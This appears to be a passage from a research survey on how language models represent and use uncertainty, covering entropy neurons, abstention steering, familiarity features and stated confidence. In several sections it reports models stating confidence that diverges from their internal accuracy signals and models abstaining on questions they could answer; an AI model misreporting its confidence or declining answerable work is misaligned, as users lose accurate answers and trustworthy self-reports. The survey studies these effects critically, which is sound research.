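Directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero can still affect the output, because the model applies layer normalisation to its final activation before the unembedding. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the activation's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. If a component makes the activation longer in one of these directions, the division shrinks everything else, including the parts that determine the token scores.

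Suppose the part of the activation that affects the scores has length 3, and the leading token scores 2 units higher than its only rival. Its probability is σ(2) = 0.88. A neuron then adds a vector of length 4 in an ignored direction at right angles to the first part. The total length becomes 5, so the gap between the scores shrinks to 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 and the leading token's probability falls to σ(1.2) = 0.77, though it still ranks first.

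Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed that some neurons in the last layer work this way. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding has about a dozen directions with almost no effect on the scores, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into them. To test the mechanism, the researchers fixed each neuron at its average activation, once letting the normalisation adjust and once holding its scale constant. Holding the scale constant removed a substantial part of the effect of fixing the neuron for six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The researchers found entropy neurons in several model families, up to Llama 2 7B.

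One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small seems to act as a hedge, making correct predictions slightly worse but preventing very large penalties when the model confidently expects the wrong token. It is also a good test case for where a confidence signal comes from. When a passage repeats, attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence and predict the token that followed it. The model becomes very confident, and the neuron becomes more active. Holding the neuron's activation at its average from the first occurrence reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70 percent. Disabling one induction head significantly lowered the neuron's activation, and disabling three brought it close to its level before the repetition.

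In this case, a separate component adjusts the model's confidence in response to the heads that make the prediction. This is closer to the version of the rival view in which separate circuits process signals from the answering circuits than it is to a fully shared computation. Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which move the output towards or away from each token's frequency in the training text. Models tend to fall back on these frequencies when they are unsure.

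This is causal evidence that models contain mechanisms that regulate confidence, in the sense of output probability. The entropy neurons lower or raise all the scores together, so they could change the 0.30 attached to "1874" but would hardly ever change which token is most likely. The experiments used ordinary web text and repeated passages, and they don't show that any of these neurons responds to doubt about a fact.

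### Whether doubt changes the path to an answer

Uncertainty might also affect how a model arrives at its answer, for example if uncertain answers took more layers to settle. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) looked for this effect in five models on 11 multiple-choice datasets in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*. They used the tuned lens, a small trained translator for each layer that turns its activation into a distribution over next tokens, to track the probability of the chosen answer letter across layers and find the layer at which the model settled on it.

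The probability of the chosen letter jumped abruptly at about the same layers for right and wrong answers, though it ended lower for wrong ones. Wrong answers also tended to settle slightly later. Across 85 combinations of model and question set, the correlation between being wrong and settling late was positive in 81, but it was mostly below 0.3 and never reached 0.5. In two of the five models, the delay was significantly larger on tasks the model was better at. Kim and colleagues take this as a hint that more capable models may learn to process uncertain questions differently, but the larger models in their sample showed no significant trend.

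The results count against a strong form of the idea that a model checks its answer and uses a different computation when the check fails. They are weaker evidence about uncertainty itself. The study treats every wrong answer as uncertain, even a confident error that nothing in the model marked as doubtful. The tuned lens also shows only what an activation implies about the next token, so it would miss a signal of uncertainty that didn't favour any answer letter.

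### Commitment during reasoning

A model has little room to change course when it answers with a multiple-choice letter, but a single word can change where a written chain of reasoning ends up. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) studied the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B as it reasoned through problems it was unsure about. At each token in a reasoning text, they substituted likely alternatives, let the model finish many times, and recorded how often it reached each final answer. The spread of those answers measures how uncertain the outcome was at that point.

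In one problem, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10 percent profit, and the model has to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The right answer is a 3 percent profit. Partway through its reasoning the model wrote the word "loss", and from there it almost always ended with a 3 percent loss. The researchers steered the model towards the right answer with a vector built from the difference between runs that reached that answer and runs that did not. Steering worked fairly well before the word "loss" and hardly at all after it. Across the tokens of this text, steering success correlated with the probability that the model would have reached the right answer without steering (R = 0.57), and the average correlation over four examples was 0.64.

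Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer while it is uncertain. But their correlation relates steering success to the probability of one particular answer, which is not quite a measure of uncertainty. The text the model has already written may also make it harder to steer. Once a steered model has written "loss", it has to contradict itself to reach the right answer, whatever its activations represent. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) uses steering to define uncertainty, so that a model is more uncertain when a smaller intervention is enough to change its output. This differs from the chance that the model is wrong, since a false answer can also take a large intervention to change.

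Zur and colleagues tested whether the text alone reveals the uncertainty by training probes to predict the distribution of final answers at each token. One probe read Llama's own activations, and the other read those of Gemma 2 2B as it processed the same text. At layer 8, the prediction error on held-out tokens was 0.11 for Llama's activations and 0.19 for Gemma's, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. Most of the predictable information was therefore in the text, but Llama's activations contained extra information about which answer it would reach. That information concerns the model's answer rather than whether the answer is correct. The test covered only ten problems, and the held-out tokens came from the same reasoning texts as the training tokens, so the probes may do worse on new problems.

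### Attention heads behind confident errors

In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (October 2026), Ren, Li and colleagues studied confident errors, which the tracing in *SCIURus* left out. They sorted the multiple-choice answers of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters into four classes, by whether the answer was right and whether its probability was at least 0.5. For each class, they gave every attention head a gate between 0 and 1 and trained the gates to reproduce the model's own answers, once with a penalty on open gates and once with a reward for them. They counted a head as supporting that class of answers if its gate stayed open both times.

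Their method switches off six to eight heads, chosen from those that support confident errors and those that do not support confident right answers. Llama 3.1 8B then had an accuracy of 0.61 and an expected calibration error of 0.049 on MMLU. Adjusting only the temperature gave 0.60 and 0.057, so the gain from switching off heads was modest. The method also improved calibration less on confident errors, its main target, than on right answers with low confidence.

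In a control experiment, Ren and colleagues switched off only the heads that supported confident errors, and accuracy on MMLU fell to 0.20, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. These may largely be the same heads the model needs to answer any question, as the shared-circuits hypothesis would suggest. But switching off a random set of heads of matched size reduced accuracy to 0.21, so the drop may instead reflect how many heads were switched off. The successful version of the experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations either, because it mixes both groups of heads and ranks them by a single score. Distinguishing them would require switching off a few of the confident-error heads at a time and checking whether confident errors become rarer while correct answers stay correct.

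## Uncertainty that decides whether the model answers or abstains

The best causal evidence that language models use uncertainty concerns whether they answer or abstain. For example, a model asked for an obscure person's birth year could reply that it doesn't know. Its uncertainty could lead it to give that reply without changing which year it favours.

### Confidence measured before the model can abstain

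In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind and four colleagues asked models the same factual questions in several phases. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a difficult question set, and gave each four options. For the question of who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate.

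In phase 1, the model had to pick one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability of its choice and calibrated it with a single temperature fitted on other questions. Because the model could not abstain in this phase, the resulting confidence can't be a by-product of a decision to abstain. GPT-4o picked the right option 63.7 percent of the time.

Phase 2 added a fifth option for declining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question did have one. GPT-4o declined 56.6 percent of the questions, got 30.0 percent right and got 13.4 percent wrong. It was right on 69.1 percent of the questions it answered, only about five points higher than in phase 1. If it had declined exactly the questions it got wrong in phase 1, it would have declined 36.3 percent and got the rest right.

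Kumaran and colleagues then modelled the probability of abstaining as

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁c),

where c is the confidence from phase 1. With confidence as the only predictor, β₀ was 2.75 and β₁ was −4.87, so a rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, of how closely Wikipedia articles matched it, or of its topic and wording. It still left most of the variation in abstention unexplained.

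The implicit threshold is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, or −β₀/β₁. The researchers put it at about 77 percent for GPT-4o, using a version of the regression that also includes difficulty. The two coefficients above imply 56 percent, so the threshold is less certain than the slope. The threshold was about 38 percent for Gemma 3 27B and about 68 percent for Qwen 80B. The researchers excluded Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4 percent of questions, so the result covers only models that abstain fairly often.

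Whether a model abstains depends on these thresholds as well as on its uncertainty. If a model with the option to decline had a calibrated confidence of 0.30 in the answer "1874", it would decline about 91 percent of the time under GPT-4o's fitted rule and about 61 percent under Gemma's.

### Steering the model towards or away from abstaining

Phase 3 tested whether changing the activations would change how often the model abstained. The researchers took questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly in phase 2 and computed a margin for each,

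m = (probability of the best answer option) − (probability of abstaining).

They averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt over 25 high-margin questions and over 25 low-margin ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector. They then added or subtracted this vector on 500 other questions, scaling it to 1.5 to 6 percent of the activation's usual length.

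Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2 percent of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 percent, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 percent. As the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5 to 93 percent between these extremes, its accuracy on them fell from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. Gemma therefore got about half of the additional questions right, which means that steering it towards low confidence made it decline many questions it could have answered correctly.

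The researchers used mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its possible mechanisms, to find out how the vector worked. They attributed 67 percent of the effect to redistributed confidence, meaning that steering moved probability from the abstention option to the answers. They attributed another 26 percent to a changed decision rule, meaning that the model abstained more or less often at the same level of confidence.

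The experiment shows that a small change at one token position can control whether Gemma answers. It is weaker evidence that the change acts on an estimate of whether the answer is right, because the researchers built the vector from a margin that includes the probability of abstaining. Gemma gave abstaining an average probability of 0.27 on the low-margin questions and 0.12 on the high-margin ones. The vector may therefore be partly an "abstain" direction, which would change how often Gemma abstains even if Gemma had no separate estimate of doubt.

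The 67 percent figure has a similar problem. The software always picks the most probable option, so the model abstains exactly when the abstention option is more probable than every answer. The measure of redistributed confidence is the change in the difference between the abstention option and the most probable answer. Because this measure is so close to the outcome, a large share was almost guaranteed, and the analysis can't show that a judgement about the answer came first.

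Gemma's activations predicted correctness only modestly (AUROC 0.59), and the information they added beyond its output probability and stated confidence did not help predict abstention (AUROC 0.51). So there is no sign that Gemma declined questions because this additional information indicated that its answer was wrong.

Yet the activations predicted abstention well beyond those two measures, with an AUROC of 0.77, even though they came from phase 1, when the model could not abstain. Controlling for difficulty, topic and the availability of relevant text only lowered this to 0.75. Kumaran and colleagues leave open what the extra information is. It could be how familiar the names in the options are, since the signal was much weaker before the model had read the options.

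### Instructed thresholds

In phase 4, the researchers told the model to answer only if it was more than T percent sure, and varied T from 0 to 100. Higher thresholds made GPT-4o abstain more often, and its confidence from phase 1 predicted abstention about as strongly as the instructed threshold did. For a confidence of c percent, it abstained half the time at

T = 1.80c − 97.6.

A calibrated model that followed the instruction would have T = c. At 80 percent confidence, GPT-4o abstained half the time when the threshold was 46, although the instruction was to answer. The formula implies that below about 54 percent confidence, it would usually abstain even with a threshold of zero.

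With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5 percent of the time until the threshold reached 80. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100. Gemma's confidence from phase 1 was the same whichever paraphrase followed, so the wording of an instruction can determine whether a model's uncertainty affects its behaviour.

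### Recognising a name

Whether a model answers or declines could also depend on how familiar the subject is. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they searched a sparse autoencoder for features that were active at the last token of the name for one group but not the other.

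They found one feature for known subjects and another for unknown ones, and both worked across all four categories. The film title "12 Angry Men" activates the known-subject feature, while the invented "20 Angry Men" activates the unknown-subject feature. Adding the unknown-subject direction to the activations of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B made it decline almost every question. Adding the known-subject direction made it decline slightly less often, and could make it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

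The autoencoder was trained on the activations of the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. This suggests that pretraining produced a signal of familiarity and that post-training connected it to abstention. The signal may also affect the answer itself. When the researchers steered the model towards "unknown", the attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a subject attended less to the subject's name.

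Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. They built a more interpretable approximation of the network and followed the connections between its features. Their account has four steps:

1. Any question in the chat format activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology.
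2. An unfamiliar name activates further features that strengthen this push.
3. A familiar name activates features for the person, which in turn activate "known answer" features.
4. The "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

Haiku declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because nothing suppressed its default refusal. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. When they inhibited those features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

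A model can answer wrongly when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It also declined without intervention when asked for a paper by the less famous Josh Batson, one of their co-authors.

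In the Karpathy case, the mechanism responded to familiarity with the person rather than to whether the model could supply a paper. This doesn't show that Haiku had an estimate that the title was wrong and didn't use it. The invented "1874" case also fits this account poorly, since an obscure name should leave the default of declining in place. A wrong birth year would be more likely if the person shared a name with someone famous, or if the model had never learned to decline.

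Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have an effect. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

### Features at their natural strength

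Strong interventions are a particular concern because Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the activations themselves, whereas Kumaran's team added at most 6 percent of the activation's length. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore retested the features from Gemma 2 2B using values that occur on real questions. They took a question about a known subject, set the unknown-subject feature to its value from a matching question about an unknown subject, and measured

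ρ = (abstention after copying − abstention on known subjects) / (abstention on unknown subjects − abstention on known subjects).

Suppose a model declines 60 percent of questions about unknown subjects and 10 percent of questions about known ones. If copying the feature's value raises the rate for known subjects from 10 to 14 percent, then ρ = 4/50 = 0.08, which means the feature reproduces 8 percent of the natural difference.

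Che and Li reproduced the strong steering effect, but copying the feature's natural values produced only a small fraction of the difference. Abstention rose substantially only when they pushed the feature beyond its natural range. Their tests detected an effect at natural values for a separate direction that controls refusals of instructions, so the tests were not simply too weak.

The model may use more than a single feature. Che and Li also tested the difference between the average activations for known and unknown subjects, which can combine many features. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this signal into questions about known subjects reproduced much of the abstention, but removing it from questions about unknown subjects had little effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the signal had a larger effect than copying it. Llama may have other copies of the signal that compensate when one is removed, as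 in the miniature model with two copies of u. The evidence that models use some signal of familiarity is therefore better than the evidence that they use any particular feature.

### When the tendency to answer wins

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for what decides the contest between answering and declining. They tested ten instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones have no definite answer, and others come with a passage that lacks the needed information. For each question they computed

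Δ = (highest score of any token that starts an answer) − (highest score of any token that starts an abstention).

A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25, so the leading answer token was about 26 times as probable as the leading abstention token. The sign of Δ matched whether the models answered or abstained in 97.6 percent of cases.

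Δ distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable ones. The researchers traced Δ to a small set of attention heads and perceptron layers, typically about 5 percent of the model. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining, which often failed to outweigh them.

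Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. The AUROC doesn't establish that, because a signal that works across many questions may be missing from the 27 percent that the models got wrong. Another of their experiments suggests that the later components aren't merely too weak. Amplifying the answer-promoting components tenfold almost eliminated mistaken abstentions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones even a thousandfold hardly reduced unsupported answers. This is possibly because the method classified components by how differently they acted on the two kinds of question, so some of those labelled abstention-promoting may not promote abstention.

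A small classifier trained on these components was 12.2 points more accurate than the sign of Δ at choosing between answering and abstaining. The components therefore contain information that the models' own decisions don't fully reflect. But, as with any probe, the classifier's success doesn't show that the models had already combined that information.

### Uncertain errors and confident errors

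Steering turns some wrong answers into abstentions more easily than others. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Afshin Sadeghi and Daniel Becker gave three models 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and allowed them to reply "I don't know". For each question they recorded the model's most likely answer and five sampled ones. They called an error uncertain if all six answers were wrong and the most likely answer appeared in at most two of the samples, and confident if it appeared in at least four.

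Their steering vector was the average activation on questions where none of the six answers was correct, minus the average on questions where at least one was. They compared it with a random direction, scaling both to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The table gives the rise in abstention in percentage points.

| Model | Uncertain errors, steered towards "unknown" | Confident errors, steered towards "unknown" | Correct answers, steered towards "unknown" | Uncertain errors, random direction |
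|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The random direction also produced more abstentions on uncertain errors than on confident ones, though far fewer overall. This suggests that uncertain answers are only slightly more likely than the alternatives, so almost any change to the activations can displace them. The gap between the two kinds of error is therefore weak evidence that steering acts on a representation of doubt. The difference between 44 and 7 points is better evidence that the "unknown" direction has a specific effect.

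It is less clear what the vector does. The models declined more than half of the PopQA questions, and those abstentions made up 68 to 92 percent of the group with no correct answer. As Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge, their vector mainly separates questions the model will decline from those it will answer correctly. It has the same weakness as the vector in Kumaran's experiment, and they did not test one built only from wrong answers. Steering towards "unknown" also rarely led the models to the right answer. Among errors for which at least one sample was correct, it corrected 11, 3 and 3 percent in the three models, while a random direction corrected 6, 6 and 9 percent.

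Their main question was whether the best direction for a probe is also the best one for steering. They compared a range of directions,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the two groups' average activations, Σ measures how much activations vary within each group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number the researchers choose. A large λ gives a direction close to Δμ, and a small one gives less weight to numbers that vary widely for other reasons.

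Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the groups differ by 1 in both. If the within-group variance is 9 for the first number and 1 for the second, the best probe gives them weights of 1/9 and 1, so it mostly reads the second number, which is less noisy. If the model's behaviour depends on the first number, steering along the probe's direction will hardly affect that behaviour.

For truthfulness, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, but steering along them moved the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as steering along Δμ. The gap was smaller for "unknown". On uncertain errors, steering along the probe's direction raised abstention by 32 points in LLaMA, compared with 44 for Δμ, and did about as well as Δμ in Qwen and Gemma. A probe can also help choose which questions to steer. When the researchers steered LLaMA only on questions that the probe flagged,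 abstention on correctly answered questions rose by 2 points instead of 7, and the model kept 65 percent of the increase in abstention on uncertain errors.

### Retreating to a vaguer answer

Someone who is unsure of an answer can give a less specific one instead of declining. A person unsure of a birth year, for example, might say "in the nineteenth century", which is less informative but more likely to be true. The philosopher Paul Grice described such trade-offs in terms of conversational norms, including being as informative as necessary and asserting only what one knows. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested whether language models also give less specific answers when they are unsure.

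The experiments used Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data. The models completed sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in", about real people, companies and products or about invented ones with similar names. The invented names rarely appeared in the training data. A linear probe on the last token of the name separated real from invented names with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. In the two models studied further, a probe just before the completion also predicted whether it would be specific, such as "Victoria", or general, such as "a place".

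The models still overwhelmingly produced specific completions for both kinds of name, although an invented person has no correct birthplace. The researchers then measured the probability the models assigned to prewritten completions. Larger models assigned higher probability to false specific completions than to true general ones, while smaller models did the reverse.

Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the models have the information needed for a retreat but no policy for using it. The behavioural result is convincing, but the probe may have learned to separate real names from names that another language model made up, which is not quite the same as detecting what Pythia knows. The comparison of ready-made completions also depends on style. Few writers continue "was born in" with "a region in his country", so a model that imitates text will give that phrase a low probability whatever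 it has learned about the person.

These are also base models, whose training rewarded likely text rather than cautious text. The study doesn't test whether instruction-tuned models give less specific answers when they are uncertain. Even a model that had learned to do so would need both doubt about "1874" and evidence that the century is right before it could answer "in the nineteenth century".

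## Uncertainty in the confidence a model states

A model can answer a question and still express doubt by saying how sure it is. Suppose a user asks how sure the model is of its answer, "1874", and it replies "90 percent". The model produces that number after the answer, and the number may differ from both the 0.30 probability it gave the answer's tokens and the 0.12 that the probe computed.

Two papers explain a model's stated confidence in ways that seem to conflict. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran et al. (2026) argue that a model evaluates its answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result and reads it out when asked. If so, "90 percent" could faithfully report a mistaken evaluation. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that a model's activations contain a good estimate of its accuracy, but that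 the model doesn't use this estimate when it states its confidence. In that case, "90 percent" would be closer to a misreport.

### First-order and second-order confidence

The DeepMind researchers borrow a distinction from Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw's 2017 account of how people judge their own decisions. In a first-order system, one signal determines both the choice and the confidence in it. In a second-order system, confidence comes from a partly separate signal that evaluates the choice.

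Suppose a person has to say whether a faint pattern is drifting left or right, and both are equally likely. The evidence x is a noisy number that averages +1 for rightward drift and −1 for leftward drift, with a variance of 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of rightward drift is σ(2x). If x is 0.4, the person says "right" with a confidence of σ(0.8) = 0.69. Because the choice follows the sign of x, the confidence in it is always σ(2|x|). This is never below 0.5, so the person never concludes that the choice was probably wrong.

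The person's confidence could instead depend on another noisy reading, z, of the same pattern. If z is −1, the confidence in "right" is σ(−2) = 0.12, and the person can recognise the error.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to language models in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, which Daw co-wrote. They treat the output probability as the first-order signal. A model that always picks the most likely token gives its chosen answer the highest confidence, so they reason that a first-order model has no basis for detecting its errors. That conclusion is too strong when there are more than two possible answers. "1874" can be the most likely year with a probability of only 0.30, and a model that read out this probability could say that its answer was probably wrong, though it couldn't rate another year as more likely. A better test of the second-order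 account is whether a model's judgements about its answers contain information that its output probabilities lack.

### A self-evaluation stored after the answer

In the main DeepMind experiments, Gemma 3 27B was given a trivia question, its own earlier answer, a line break, and then instructions to rate the answer in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model gave its rating after a final colon. It might compute its confidence only at that colon, or compute it earlier and store it. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the activation at the line break can't reflect the request for a rating. If changing that activation changes the rating, the model must already have computed something there that its confidence depends on.

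The researchers first steered the model with a vector, which they computed by averaging the activations for 25 answers that it had rated with high confidence and subtracting the average for 25 that it had rated with low confidence. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the stated confidence and subtracting it lowered the confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

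In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the tokens of confidently rated answers with average vectors, which made the stated confidence fall to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the line break in layer 25 alone recovered 24 percent of the lost confidence. Restoring the next token's activation recovered none of it.

Ablation produced a similar pattern. Replacing the activation at the line break with an average over many answers partly disrupted the ratings, while the same change at the next token did not. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, ablating the line break had no effect. The researchers suggest that the reasoning text also held the information.

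The swap experiment tested whether the line break stores only the content of the answer. When the researchers copied the line break's activation from a question with a low-confidence answer into one with a high-confidence answer, the stated confidence fell. The reverse swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than those from swapping between two questions with similar confidence, a control that measured how much any foreign activation disrupts the model.

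Finally, the researchers blocked attention between particular tokens to trace how the information travels, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20 percent of ratings, with the largest effect around layers 22 to 28. Blocking the final colon's attention to the line break changed about 21 percent, around layers 30 to 36. Blocking the colon's direct attention to the question and answer changed about 10 percent, no more than a control did. The information thus seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

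The route was harder to trace in the full prompt. Stopping the colon from attending to the line break had no effect there, perhaps because the information also travelled through the more than one hundred tokens of instructions. Stopping all later tokens from attending to the last token of the answer changed 50 percent of ratings, but only 20 percent changed if the line break could still attend to it. So the line break relays much of the information, though apparently not all of it.

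The researchers call the evaluation automatic because it happens before the model is told that it will have to give a rating. However, the prompt opens by telling the model that it will see a question with an answer it gave before, which may itself lead the model to evaluate the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't quite show that a model evaluates its answer unprompted when it says "1874" in an ordinary conversation. An evaluation that depends on the finished answer also comes too late to influence that answer, although it could affect what the model writes next.

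### How much the stored evaluation explains

The researchers also measured how well the activation at the line break predicts the stated confidence. Six summaries of the output log probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the first token's, together explained 10 percent of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the line break's activation at layer 40 explained a further 38 percent. This share depends on the method, since a separate regression on the line break's activation alone explained about 75 percent. Interventions at the line break worked best at layers before layer 40, so the 38 percent describes what can be decoded at layer 40, not how much of the stated confidence the model takes from that layer.

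Despite the extra information, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. If the evaluation is richer than the output probability, as the researchers say, some of what it adds must have little to do with whether the answer is right.

They then tested the token just before the answer, whose activation produces the answer's first token. If stated confidence were read from the signals that chose the answer, intervening on this activation should change it. Steering, patching and ablation had no more effect there than at the control position, yet a probe on the activation explained about 20 percent of the variance in stated confidence. Probes could also decode both correctness and confidence from the token after the line break and from an earlier colon in the instructions,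 but interventions at those tokens had no effect.

The answer was already written in the prompt, so steering the token before it could not change which answer the model evaluated. The null result shows only that the evaluation doesn't directly use the activation at that token. The evaluation could still use the same stored facts, or many of the same layers, as the computation that chose the answer, so the result is compatible with the shared circuits that Teplica and colleagues describe.

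### Errors that a model can detect and correct

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the stored evaluation helps a model recognise its mistakes. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, 75.5 percent of them correctly. The researchers then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct. It confirmed 98 percent of its right answers but also 68 percent of its wrong ones. When it then answered again, its accuracy rose to 79.2 percent.

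Among the wrong answers, the output probability did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48), but the model's earlier stated confidence did (0.74), and a probe on the line break reached 0.96. The second-order account requires this kind of information, which the output probability does not contain, at least as an average over the answer's tokens. However, the probe predicts the model's own verdict, so when the model confirms a wrong answer, a probe that predicts this verdict also treats the answer as correct.

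Another test looked at 856 wrong answers that the model replaced, about a third of them with the right answer. Stated confidence barely predicted which replacements would be right (0.52), and the probe was a modest predictor (0.61). In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe scored 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the best combination of output signals. The activations may therefore contain some information about whether the model can find a better answer, beyond its uncertainty about the first one. The Gemma probe scored much higher, 0.81 to 0.86, when the researchers replaced the model's answer with a wrong one of their own. But the model's original answer was often right in those cases, so the probe may mostly predict whether the model can answer the question correctly at all.

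The causal evidence resembles that for stated confidence. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages nearly eliminated error detection, and restoring the activation at the line break recovered about 74 percent of it. Ablating the line break alone had no effect on it. Ablating the last token of the answer impaired it a lot at some layers, and ablating both impaired it more. The two positions seem to hold copies of the same signal, like u and u′ in the miniature model.

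### Accuracy and stated confidence as separate directions

Miao and Ungar studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They prompted each model to solve a problem, to rate its confidence that it could solve the problem, or to do both. For each problem they sampled 50 solutions and recorded the fraction that were correct.

A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the end of the solve-only prompt predicted this fraction with a correlation of 0.80. Another probe, trained on the rating-only prompt, predicted the confidence the model would state. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors was below 0.04 at every layer (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model's activations contain a signal of when it is likely to be wrong, but that the text it generates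 does not reflect this signal. They call the resulting miscalibration a failure of readout.

A cosine near 0 between two probe directions is weak evidence that the probes measure different quantities. The typical size of the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is about 1/√d. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions, that is 0.017, and about 95 percent of random pairs fall within 0.033 of zero. Two probes for related quantities could easily have a cosine this low. Kumaran and colleagues draw a similar inference from a cosine of 0.007 between their error-detection probe and a P(IK) probe, although they also show by regression that the error-detection signal adds information to P(IK).

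Moreover, the angle between two weight vectors doesn't show how closely their scores are related. For probes w₁ and w₂, the correlation between the scores is

(w₁·Σw₂) / √((w₁·Σw₁)(w₂·Σw₂)),

where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the activation's numbers. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 between them. A probe that reads only the first number and a probe that reads only the second are exactly orthogonal, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.9. Both could be measuring the same doubt.

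The two probes also read activations from different prompts. The accuracy probe read an activation just before the model began a solution, while the confidence probe read one just before it wrote a number. Different probe weights would therefore be unsurprising even if the model relied on the same estimate in both cases.

Miao and Ungar partly answer these objections in an appendix that compares sets of ten accuracy directions and ten confidence directions on matched activations. The average angle between the sets was 76.0 to 79.6 degrees, about the same as the 79.1 degrees for random sets. In a more useful test, removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96 to 99 percent of its predictive power, and removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72 to 96 percent. So neither probe depends on the other's directions. The two signals look largely distinct,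 but some link remained, since the strongest correlation between scores from the two sets was mostly between 0.23 and 0.36.

The result also changes with the method. When Miao and Ungar used differences between average activations instead of probe weights, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions reached +0.26 with the rating-only prompt and −0.63 with the prompt that asked for both. They call this reversal "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it. However, they describe using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so written reasoning can't have caused the reversal.

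### Steering confidence towards the probe's estimate

Miao and Ungar also built a steering vector for stated confidence. They asked the model each question with 11 different instructions, from extreme caution to none at all, and compared its activations when it stated high confidence with those when it stated low confidence. Each comparison was within a single question, so question difficulty could not explain the difference. On mathematics problems, steering moved Llama's average stated confidence from 45 percent to as low as 18 and as high as 86. These shifts required vectors up to 75 percent as long as a typical activation, compared with 6 or 15 percent in the main DeepMind steering experiments.

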